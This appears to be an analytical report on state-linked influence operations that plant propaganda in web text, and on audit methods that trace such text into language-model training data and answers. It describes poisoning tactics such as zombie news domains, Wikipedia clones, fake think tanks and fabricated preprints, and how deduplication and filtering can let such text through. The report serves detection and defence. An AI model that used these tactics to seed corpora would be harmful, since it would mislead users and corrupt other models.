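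### Newspapers that return without their staff

The Ashland Daily Tidings, a newspaper founded in southern Oregon in 1876, closed in 2023. Its website then reappeared with a list of eight contributors. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2024), found that none of them was a reporter working in the area and that the stories appeared to be other publications' articles rewritten by AI. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reports that a former Tidings journalist now edits a new local outlet. That outlet had to build its standing from nothing, while the revived site kept the old paper's name and the links pointing to it.

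Other revived sites also use the names of real journalists. The new owners of The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a technology site that had been inactive for years, published apparently machine-written articles under the byline of a reporter who had worked there more than a decade earlier. A reader who checked the byline would have found a real person with a good reputation. 404 Media reported that the new owners also replaced the reporter's photograph with a generated one and republished the site's old articles after running them through a summarising tool.

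Reviving defunct sites under their old names is common. *Wired* traced more than 2,000 revived sites to one entrepreneur in Serbia, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. They included the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and a former official Vatican website. There are many suitable names, since at least 2,500 American newspapers closed between 2005 and 2022, according to a New York Times figure quoted in Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*.

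Most of these new owners of closed newspapers' domains seem to want advertising income, not political influence. Their sites show that a closed newspaper's standing is easy to acquire, but nobody has measured how much of their text entered a training corpus or how much it changed a model's answers. The main risk is for developers who keep lists of reputable newspapers by domain name, because a closed paper's entry also admits whatever the domain's next owner publishes. Developers could avoid this by giving each domain an end date, after which new text from it is excluded.

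Someone inspecting a site can usually detect the change from archived copies. Twin Cities Business used them to show that one revived site's domain had belonged to a newspaper in Georgia. Typical signs are a gap of months or years in the archived copies, a new registration date and suddenly broader subject matter. The bylines may belong to people who have moved to other jobs. The domain's rank may look normal because the old backlinks are still in place.

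### The Pravda network

The Pravda network copies other publishers' material in bulk, so it does not need an old domain. (It is separate from the Russian newspaper Pravda and the Ukrainian news site Ukrainska Pravda.) Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted 193 sites. The sites relayed material from Russian news agencies, pro-Russian social media accounts and the websites of official bodies, and did no reporting of their own. A year later, the American Sunlight Project estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year.

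*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 study by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, traces the network to 2014. The first site covered Crimean news, and later ones were aimed at Ukraine. By 2025 the network had targeted more than eighty countries and regions, relying heavily on machine translation.

False content can seem credible when many sites appear to agree on it. Someone who finds a story on ten differently named sites may conclude that ten editors judged it worth publishing, when one piece of software copied it. Language models can make a similar mistake. Schuster and colleagues showed that repeating a text once could make it outweigh a government source.

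Deduplication should catch many of the copies in any one language. It would miss translations, because software that compares five-word sequences finds almost none in common between a French text and its Polish version, so one story could survive once in every language the network uses. In a language with little text online, that single copy could be a noticeable share of the training text on the subject.

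An inspector would see that sites for different countries share the same layout and stories, contain no original reporting, and use phrases that only make sense as literal translations from Russian. Grouping the pages by story rather than by domain makes the copying easier to recognise.

It is less certain whether the operators want to reach language models. The American Sunlight Project inferred this because the sites seem to be designed with little regard for human readers. The inference is reasonable, since 3.6 million articles a year is far more than the sites' visitors could want. But the network is eight years older than ChatGPT. Posts linking to it on Wikipedia and X began to increase sharply in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and nine months before ChatGPT appeared. The European Union banned RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, soon after the invasion, and a network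 of unfamiliar sites can spread their stories despite such restrictions. The operators may also be paid by the article or simply want search traffic.

These motives are compatible, and a network built to evade sanctions could later have taken on a second purpose. Establishing the motive would take evidence of what the operators planned, such as a contract or internal messages, but the published case rests on how the sites look and behave. The sites pose the same risk to a training corpus whatever the motive.

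### When reputable pages cite the copies

A link from a respected page raises a site's score whether the page endorses the site or warns against it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, analysed citations of the Pravda network on other websites and found that more than 80% treated it as a credible source. Most of these citations therefore also encouraged readers to trust the network.

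DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 Wikipedia links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together almost four fifths of the total. English was third with 133. Bashkir and Tatar, two minority languages of Russia, had 28 and 25, about as many as French, although far fewer people speak them.

DFRLab considers some of the linking strategic, pointing to bursts of activity and to biographies of the same people in several languages. The evidence for coordination is weak. Prominent people often have biographies in many languages, and volunteers who translate an article often keep its footnotes. The study does not identify who added the links. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the affected pages document Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operation would be unlikely to promote. A simpler explanation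 for at least some of the links is that editors searched for a source on a local event and found the Pravda copy.

Wikipedia's links to Pravda sites probably did little for the sites' standing. Wikipedia marks its external links "nofollow", so search engines and Common Crawl's crawler should give the cited sites little or no credit. The larger risk is that an editor repeats a false claim in an article and cites a Pravda site for it. A developer's extraction software may then keep the sentence but drop the footnote, and the model would learn the claim as part of an encyclopedia article. The affected pages are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's more than 60 million articles, but they are concentrated on the war and on people connected with it.

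On X, by contrast, most of the Community Notes that DFRLab and CheckFirst examined linked to Pravda sites to debunk them. Community Notes are corrections and background that users attach to other people's posts, and the 153 in the study dated from late 2023 to early 2025. In about 110, users gave evidence against a claim, and in about 70 they called it fake or fabricated. Roughly 25 dealt with a February 2025 story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars such as Angelina Jolie and Ben Stiller. A program that counted links would have treated each correction as an endorsement of the network. Corrections were also much rarer than promotion, since a limited sample from January to early March 2025 contained 2,018 posts promoting the network's main site.

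An auditor has to read the sentence around each link and sort the citations into those that rely on the linked site and those that criticise it. On Wikipedia, the edit history also shows which account added each link and when. An account that has added the same few domains to many articles deserves more suspicion than a regular editor who added one of them once.

Some operations instead link from their own pages to respected ones. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that redirected visitors to genuine news articles to make its accounts look trustworthy. This tactic works on readers but doesn't raise a site's ranking in Common Crawl.

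### Wikipedia clones and the Social Design Agency

There is written evidence that a different Russian operation intended to reach AI systems. The Social Design Agency is a Moscow company under American, British and European sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation, and Meta has linked it to the Doppelgänger campaign. In Bloomberg, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. They include plans for networks of reference sites, news outlets and think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots.

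Most of the files lack the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine, partly because the style resembles papers disclosed in 2024. Baker and Bengani also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in screenshots had existed. Almost all of them had the same Russian network address, which also appears in the files, a match that a forger would have found hard to arrange.

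Genuine plans can still fail, and an agency with performance targets has a motive to exaggerate. The table separates the agency's statements from what reporters could see for themselves.

| Project | In the agency's papers | Seen by reporters |
|---|---|---|
| German reference site | 200,000 web pages already created by January 2026; goals of editing 100 articles a month and using them to "train" six AI platforms a month | No site identified |
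| Armenian copy of Wikipedia | A proposal from April 2026, with a forecast of 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites registered in January 2026 with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia; the host suspended them on 9 June |
| False think tanks | A plan to fill the web with articles favourable to the Kremlin | One site that rewrites other institutes' papers |

The figure of 200,000 German pages is plausible, because software can copy Wikipedia quickly and its licence allows copying. But the papers do not name the site, so nobody outside the agency has been able to confirm it. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* summarises a report on the same project by the German news site T-Online. That report also relies on internal agency documents, so it does not independently confirm that the site exists. The goal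 of "training" six AI platforms is also vague. The agency cannot train another company's model, so the word may mean publishing pages for crawlers, entering text into chatbots, or something else.

In the Armenian case, the three sites are real, but the evidence connecting them to the proposal is circumstantial. They already existed three months before the proposal's date. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and one site's host was an American-registered company with a Turkish office. Websites run by a group that works with the agency credited pictures to that site, although the pictures were available elsewhere. The credits made an obscure site look like a source that others use.

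The copied pages had small, deliberate changes. An article about the Armenian diaspora, for example, no longer mentioned the end of the Soviet Union. A reviewer can find such changes by comparing each page with the Wikipedia version from the same period and reading only the differences. Deliberate edits tend to cluster around certain people and events, while accidental differences should be scattered or trivial.

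The Armenian sites had no visible effect on the election of 7 June, which Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of Russian false stories, won decisively. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last, because they lack the editors needed to keep them current. That is a good argument about human readers, but a single crawl is enough to put a copy into a training corpus. Deduplication could make the problem worse, because Dolma 3 keeps only the newest page in a group of near-copies. If the crawler visited a clone after Wikipedia, the altered page could replace the original in the web portion of the corpus. Developers who add Wikipedia separately would have the correct version as well.

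Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that she worried more about small languages, because AI companies may employ too few people who can read them. Armenian is a likely example, although the cloned sites that reporters found were in Russian.

Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia founded in 2023, uses the same technique but does not hide its origin. It also began as a copy of Wikipedia, and its editors changed the account of the 2022 massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, to call it a "provocation". Developers can decide how to treat Ruwiki because they know what it is, but the agency's projects depend on nobody recognising them.

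### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank whose website dates from February 2025, borrowed the reputations of real scholars. It presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. A group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, promoted the institute, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

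OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article, on migration, came from a respected American institute but was credited to an Australian professor of food science. Brandt reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, appeared on the site but had never heard of the institute behind it, and that UNICEF denied being its partner.

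The copied articles were mostly sound research and were probably there to lend credibility to the rest of the site, which included a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and marked down Western countries, and hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union. A fact-checker who sampled the site at random might have found only the author names to be false.

In response to coverage in the French newspaper Le Monde, the institute rejected the allegations in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Brandt noted that the statement had no named signatory and did not address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected with the operators in Russia.

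Meta removed 24 accounts and pages connected with the operation, which had only a few hundred followers in total. The operation's Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI emphasised the institution the operators had built more than the audience they had reached. The design would suit the preference for institutional names that Schuster and colleagues found in models, but none of the three reports includes a test of whether any language model had absorbed or cited the index.

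The signs were easy to find. Searching for a distinctive sentence from an article leads to the original, which has an earlier date and a different author. The supposed experts' own web pages do not mention the institute. One report called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", a phrase readers would not find in any German newspaper. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname in Germany, and a translation program had evidently left the word untranslated.

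### False text on someone else's domain

Lists of suspicious domains do not catch false text on a trusted site. Attackers can put it there by exploiting a security weakness. In June 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that scammers had uploaded advertisements for hacking services to the official websites of several US state governments and universities. These were commercial spam, but a crawler would have recorded political text uploaded the same way under the same official domains. An inspector would notice that the pages are unrelated to the rest of the site and that no menu or department page links to them.

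Political operations can often place false content on trusted sites without hacking them, because many sites publish outside contributions. According to ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command, Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write commentary as "Dr. Manuel Godsin", an academic who did not exist, and placed pro-Kremlin articles in mainstream African media. Each article gained credibility from a newspaper's domain and an academic title. A search for the author's university page, earlier papers or co-authors would have shown that he was invented.

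Other sites charge for publication. Meta found that a Russian state-linked organisation had placed favourable coverage of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on "pay-to-play" news sites. One was called Wall Street Publication, which sounds like an established financial newspaper. The organisation then advertised the coverage and surveyed Americans about their opinion of Dmitriev. Extraction software will probably keep the text of a paid article, but it may discard the part of the page that labels the article as paid, if there is a label.

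Academic platforms offer more standing than a paid news site. Meta reports that the Burke Institute's operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting platforms. It does not say how many papers were involved or whether any chatbot repeated them. A Swedish experiment provides better evidence of what can happen after fabricated papers are posted on such platforms.

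Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and attributed it to computer screens. Two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, and two preprints (papers released without peer review) followed on an academic networking site on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). The preprints' lead author did not exist, and their acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", the fictional school in *Star Trek*.

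*Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026) recounts that major chatbots were diagnosing bixonimania, an invented condition, within weeks. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids to ChatGPT might have heard about it. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three scientists in India also cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. Until then, the false condition had a citation in the reviewed literature, which a cautious reader would normally take as a sign that experts had checked it.

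The earliest answers probably came from live search, since developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it. Later answers could have come from live search or training data. The experiment was an unusually easy case because the word did not exist before March 2024, so the planted pages had no earlier content to compete with.

Every account of bixonimania led back to the same two preprints and two blog posts, with no patients, clinics or other research groups behind them. Tracing references works as a check on any claim that seems to have several sources, and it is more reliable than judging the site that hosts the text.

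Meta says it filters content from known influence operations out of its training data. This makes filtering a more plausible reason why DFRLab could not get a Llama model to reproduce Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News", although Meta does not say when it started filtering. Such a filter depends on the developer recognising the operation's material. Blocking the Burke Institute's own domain is simple, but few developers would block an entire research platform to exclude a handful of papers, so they would have to find the papers one by one.

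## Finding planted text in a corpus and tracing it into a model

An auditor who suspects that planted text has reached a language model can trace it in five steps.

| Step | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| List suspect domains and texts | Nothing yet, but it defines the search | That the list is complete |
| Count captures in the crawl index | The crawler stored pages from those domains | That a developer kept them, or that no other site carries the same text |
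| Match wording across all domains in the finished corpus | The text is in the corpus, and roughly how much of it | Who copied whom, or what a model learned |
| Run completion tests on a base model, with a control text | The model trained on the text or a close copy | Which site supplied it, or, if the test fails, that the model never saw it |
| Train a small model with and without the material | The text can change a model's answers | That it changed the answers of a particular commercial model |

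### Listing texts as well as domains

A list of domains is easy to compile, but it misses planted text on sites outside the list. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the marked pages, because mainstream sites also carried such material. The study examined search results rather than training data, but a corpus collected from the same web is likely to have the same problem.

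The auditor therefore also needs the texts themselves, and researchers have built several collections to start from. CheckFirst maintains a dashboard of Pravda articles, which DFRLab used for its audit. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) introduces a corpus of French articles in the style of press reports and attributes them to the Russian campaign Storm-1516.

Waight and colleagues used two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. Those links were predictions, so the collection probably includes some articles that did not follow a script. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

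Each text on the list needs a publication date, because a model cannot have learned from a page that appeared after its cut-off. At this stage the auditor should also choose control texts that are of the same type and length but unconnected with the operation. Some should date from after the cut-off, so that the model can complete them only by guessing.

### Counting captures and opening the copies

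Anyone can search Common Crawl's index by domain. In November 2024, the whole archive contained 37 articles from the Pravda network's main English-language site. DFRLab found that by November 2025 it contained about 40,000.

DFRLab gives two reasons for the increase. The site's robots.txt file directs crawlers to a sitemap, and Common Crawl's crawler had probably begun to treat the domain as more valuable. An auditor could test the second reason by checking whether the domain's rank rose before the increase. The site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them, so the archive may still lack a large part of the site.

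DFRLab predicts that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A count of captures doesn't justify that certainty, because developers may filter out the pages.

The auditor should also open a sample of the stored copies, because the index lists a page even if its copy contains no article. DFRLab found many Glassbridge pages in the index, but every copy it checked had no article text. Counting those copies as text would have greatly exaggerated the operation's reach.

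### Searching a finished corpus by domain

An auditor has to search a finished corpus to learn what got through the filters. The quickest way is to search by domain, as Li and colleagues did for state media. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over each outlet. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for the outlets and checked the suggestions by hand. They then collected every page with a matching address from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2.

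Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% to 93% between 2013 and 2025, but state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same years, after a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of the whole corpus:

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
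| Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, share of all English pages | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled state media takes up only slightly more of the corpus than it did in 2013, but independent state media has almost disappeared. Li and colleagues found two abrupt shifts. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold as publishers barred crawlers.

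The labels also affect the result, because the 2025 labels newly count Voice of America and its sister outlets as controlled. These outlets supply 58.3% of the 15.7 million American pages, the largest national total in English. With the 2022 labels, the shares are 33% and 82% instead of 39% and 93%, so controlled outlets would go from about 0.12% to 0.16% of all English pages. The conclusion is the same, but an auditor who compares years should repeat the count with an older set of labels.

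A more basic limitation of domain searches is that many corpora do not record where all their text came from. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open corpus built from earlier filtered versions of Common Crawl. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on their project's website, only 141.1 million of the corpus's 189.5 million Chinese documents have reliable web addresses, so a search by domain would have missed about a quarter of them.

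### Matching wording across all domains

Waight and colleagues therefore compared the text itself. Like deduplication software, theirs compared overlapping runs of five words, in this case between CulturaX's Chinese documents and the two collections. Their measure, cosine similarity, is easiest to see when no run occurs twice in the same document:

similarity = c / √(a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of runs in the two documents, and c is the number they share. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. Suppose a scripted article has 400 runs and a web page has 1,600, because the page also contains other stories and advertisements. If they share 160 runs, the similarity is 160/√(400 × 1,600) = 0.2, the minimum for a match. The shared runs make up 40% of the article but only 10% of the page.

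Deduplication would almost never catch this pair. Its similarity by FineWeb's measure is the 160 shared runs divided by the 1,840 distinct ones, or only about 0.09. A deduplicated corpus can therefore still contain the same planted passage on thousands of pages.

Waight and colleagues chose the cut-off by having two research assistants read pairs of documents and judge whether one had copied from the other or both from a third. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. The proportions were higher for closer matches. Anyone applying the method to another language or type of text should repeat this check, because stock phrases vary and a cut-off that suits Chinese news may not suit other text.

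The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24% and was highest for plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a government or news site on the researchers' list, so blocking all of those sites would have left almost nine tenths of the matched documents in the corpus. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

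The 12.2% may be an underestimate, because the list of news sites was incomplete. Not all the matches come from republished propaganda, however. Most of the matched documents share only passages with the state texts, and Waight and colleagues think the more common cause is the spread of official phrases across the Chinese internet. A local office's description of its annual plan could match because it uses the Party's standard language, even if nobody planted it. The match rate therefore measures how far official wording has spread, whether or not it was deliberately planted.

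They found about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own domain. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording instead of counting pages by domain, they found copies in 0.13% of documents, which lowered the ratio to about 12. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same method for both counts.

Searches for matching wording miss translations and thorough paraphrases. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media using a method that could find both. A language model extracted individual statements from 269,001 articles and rewrote each in English so that it made sense on its own. Software then grouped statements with similar meanings. This takes far more computing than counting runs of words, but an auditor could limit it to documents about one suspect claim.

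### Why the share within a subject matters most

The number of captures gives a first estimate of how much text could enter a corpus. In the HALFLIFE study, which ran crawled pages through Dolma 3's filters, 5.5% of pages passed the last three steps. If the 40,000 captured Pravda pages passed at the same rate, the corpus would contain

40,000 × 0.055 = 2,200 pages

Pravda pages differ from the average crawl pages assumed in the calculation. All 40,000 are in English, so the language filter should remove few of them. Without that filter, the other two rates give 0.288 × 0.471, or about 13.6%, which leaves about 5,400 pages. Deduplication could lower that number a lot because the network mostly copies other sites, and a blocklist could reduce it to zero.

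In a corpus of six billion documents, roughly the size of Dolma 3's web text after filtering, 2,200 pages would be about one in 2.7 million. That sounds negligible, but a model learns about an event mostly from the documents that discuss it. The next table divides the 2,200 pages between two subjects, with invented numbers for the division and for the other documents:

| Subject | Planted documents | Other documents | Planted share |
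|---|---|---|---|
| The war in Ukraine as a whole | 2,100 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| One laboratory in a small town | 100 | 10 | 91% |

The smaller group of planted pages is more dangerous because little else in the corpus contradicts it. The most heavily falsified training sets that Churina and colleagues tried also contained little to contradict the false content.

The planted share within a subject is also easier to estimate than the number of surviving pages. If planted and reliable pages pass the filters at the same rate, that rate cancels out, and the auditor can calculate the share from the crawl without knowing how the filters work. If reliable pages are twice as likely to pass, the odds in the second row fall from 10:1 to 5:1, and the planted share is still 83%.

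In real corpora, too, text that is rare overall can be common within one topic or language. State-coordinated wording appears in 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents but in nearly a quarter of those about Central Committee meetings. State media of every kind supplied only about 30,000 pages to the Uyghur part of FineWeb-2, fewer than the 40,000 captures of one English Pravda site, but those pages make up 17.8% of all the Uyghur text. Turkmen (8.3%), Belarusian (7.8%) and Khmer (6.8%) also have high shares, mostly from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%) have similar shares from independent public broadcasters, so a high share alone does not indicate propaganda.

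One country's outlets can also dominate a subject in a language with plenty of text. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most Crimea-related topics, the Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements. The comparison leaves out private media, which publish much more in English, so an auditor would have to count their articles too to find Russia's share of all English text on Crimea.

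To measure the share for a suspect claim, the auditor searches the corpus for relevant names and places to collect every document on the subject. A person or a language model then labels each document as supporting the claim, rejecting it, or mentioning it without taking a position. The labels are needed because counting keyword matches alone would include fact-checks among the copies of the falsehood.

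### Completion tests and what to compare them with

Once the auditor knows that a text is in a corpus, or has good reason to suspect it, a completion test can show whether a model has memorised it. A base model is better for this than a chatbot, which may refuse to continue the text. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, partly because so few base models of that size are publicly available. The table sets its results beside what it found in Common Crawl:

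| Material | In Common Crawl | Completion test |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not possible, because most of the text is newer than the model |
| RT article on biological laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Nearly word for word |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No content reproduced |
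| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells | No content reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge domains | Full text | One release almost word for word, as well as companies' phone numbers and addresses |

The 40,000 Pravda pages are in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that a model learned from them. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The model's knowledge cut-off is December 2023, when Common Crawl held almost nothing from Pravda's English site. Testing whether a model learned from the pages would take a large base model with a cut-off in late 2025 or later. The evidence about a trained model comes from RT and the press releases.

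The phone numbers are strong evidence of memorisation, because a model cannot work out a phone number from a company's name. They are weaker evidence of the source, because companies list their numbers on many websites. The source of the documentary press release is also uncertain, because PR Newswire carried it too.

DFRLab does not mention a control text. This matters little for a long news article, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce one by chance. But a control is essential for short or formulaic passages, and Waight and colleagues designed their second study around one.

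The researchers could not search the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models could recite. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other text as a control. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase, with each model set to choose its most probable continuation. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

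The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the control phrases. The researchers excluded phrases that a model refused to complete, and the Claude models refused often.

To check whether the state-coordinated phrases were just easily guessed political clichés, Waight and colleagues counted how many different endings followed each opening in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one ending for 44% of the control phrases, but for 6.5% of the state-coordinated ones. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often as the control phrases. A stricter definition of a match roughly halved the completion rates for state phrases.

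They suggest that the models recall these phrases because the state repeats them so often. Their counts do not quite fit that explanation, because the openings of the control phrases were much more common in the CulturaX sample, with a median of 3,469 occurrences against 89 for the openings of the state's phrases. The companies' own corpora may contain more copies of state newspapers than CulturaX, whose developers removed duplicates, but outsiders cannot check this.

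Phrases can spread without the articles they came from, so Waight and colleagues also tested whole passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day and picked three consecutive sentences at random from each. Given the first half of a passage, the five models completed the second half in 50 cases, from 37 different passages. This is a tiny fraction of the attempts, but the researchers only meant to show that full articles were in the training data.

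Eight of the 50 cases are weaker evidence because they are from messages of condolence that Xi sent after an aircraft fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. Such messages follow a set form, so a model that had read other condolences could produce much of the wording. Several completions of long passages from speeches and official announcements are harder to explain that way. Newer and larger models complete more of the twenty-word phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the project's website.

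### Training with and without the material

A model that can recite a phrase does not necessarily give answers that support it. To find out whether a text changes answers, a researcher can train copies of one model on different material and ask them the same questions.

In their third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on little Chinese text. They further trained three copies, each on up to 64,000 documents: one on scripted news, one on other news from state-controlled papers, and one on ordinary Chinese web text without state-coordinated wording. They matched the two news collections by topic, year and length, and the web text by length. They then tuned all three copies, and a fourth without the further training for comparison, on the same English instructions.

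The researchers asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each new answer with the untouched model's and chose the one more favourable to China's government. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer won almost 80% of the time, compared with about half if the training had made no difference. The study limited each document to 512 tokens, so the articles totalled at most 3.3 million tokens.

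Training on the other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the 80% therefore comes from training on any Chinese text, and the differences between the three copies better measure what the scripting added.

The original model and the copy trained on web text both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The pattern was less clear when the question was whether Chinese local elections are fair. The copy trained on web text answered that they are and described a multi-party system, while the copy trained on unscripted state news mentioned unfair rules. Single answers are therefore unreliable, so an auditor needs a large set of questions.

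The 80% is the share of comparisons the new model won, and it does not measure how much more favourable its answers were. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own and found the same order among the three copies. The result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it.

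Two features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. The scripted articles came last, when training has the most effect. The tuning that followed was mostly in English, and the effect shrank when the researchers translated it into Chinese. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

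An auditor could adapt the design to test a suspect claim by training two copies of a small model. One would train on a sample of the corpus that includes the planted documents, and the other on the same sample with accurate reports on the subject in their place. Spreading the documents through the sample, instead of adding them at the end, would make the test more realistic. If only the first copy repeats the claim, the documents can cause the small model to repeat it at that dose. A larger model could still react differently.

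The same with-and-without comparison works for retrieved pages, without any training. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries involved. The models answered from memory, from Wikipedia articles or from state media articles.

Models shifted most toward the publishing country's claims when they were given only that country's outlets and the articles were in English, which governments use to address foreigners. The English articles may be more one-sided, or claims in English may influence models more, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

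When given articles from all the claimant countries together, the models produced answers that were more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as the standard of factual accuracy. State media lowered agreement with that standard in eight of sixteen comparisons and raised it in two. Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight, unsurprisingly, since the expected answers also came from Wikipedia. Because the borders are disputed, an answer that moves away from Wikipedia suggests that the articles influenced the model, but the answer is not necessarily wrong.

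### From small models to commercial ones

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the suspect text, so Waight and colleagues looked for a pattern that such text should leave in the model's answers. A model draws more on Chinese training data when asked a question in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. If it has learned from Chinese state media, its answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

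The fourth study put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language each was originally in. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

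With language models as judges, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In both families the larger model showed the bigger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with questions that people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the pattern does not depend on how the researchers worded their questions.

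The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Each country's own media therefore probably supply much of the training text about its politics in that language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about it tended to be in its own language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language.

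Waight and colleagues state that none of the six studies is decisive by itself and that each has other possible explanations. They examined several of these:

| Alternative explanation | What they did about it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text is kinder to China even without state control | Trained a copy of Llama on Chinese web text from which they had removed state-coordinated wording | State pressure may also have shaped the remaining text, through censorship for example |
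| Models answer more warmly in some languages whatever the subject | Asked about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries | Differences that affect only questions about the home country |
| English is an unusual standard of comparison | Repeated the 37-country study with Spanish and Chinese | The pattern did not hold for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the standard |
| Language models are biased judges | Corrected the fourth study's results using human judgments | The correction did not cover the other studies |

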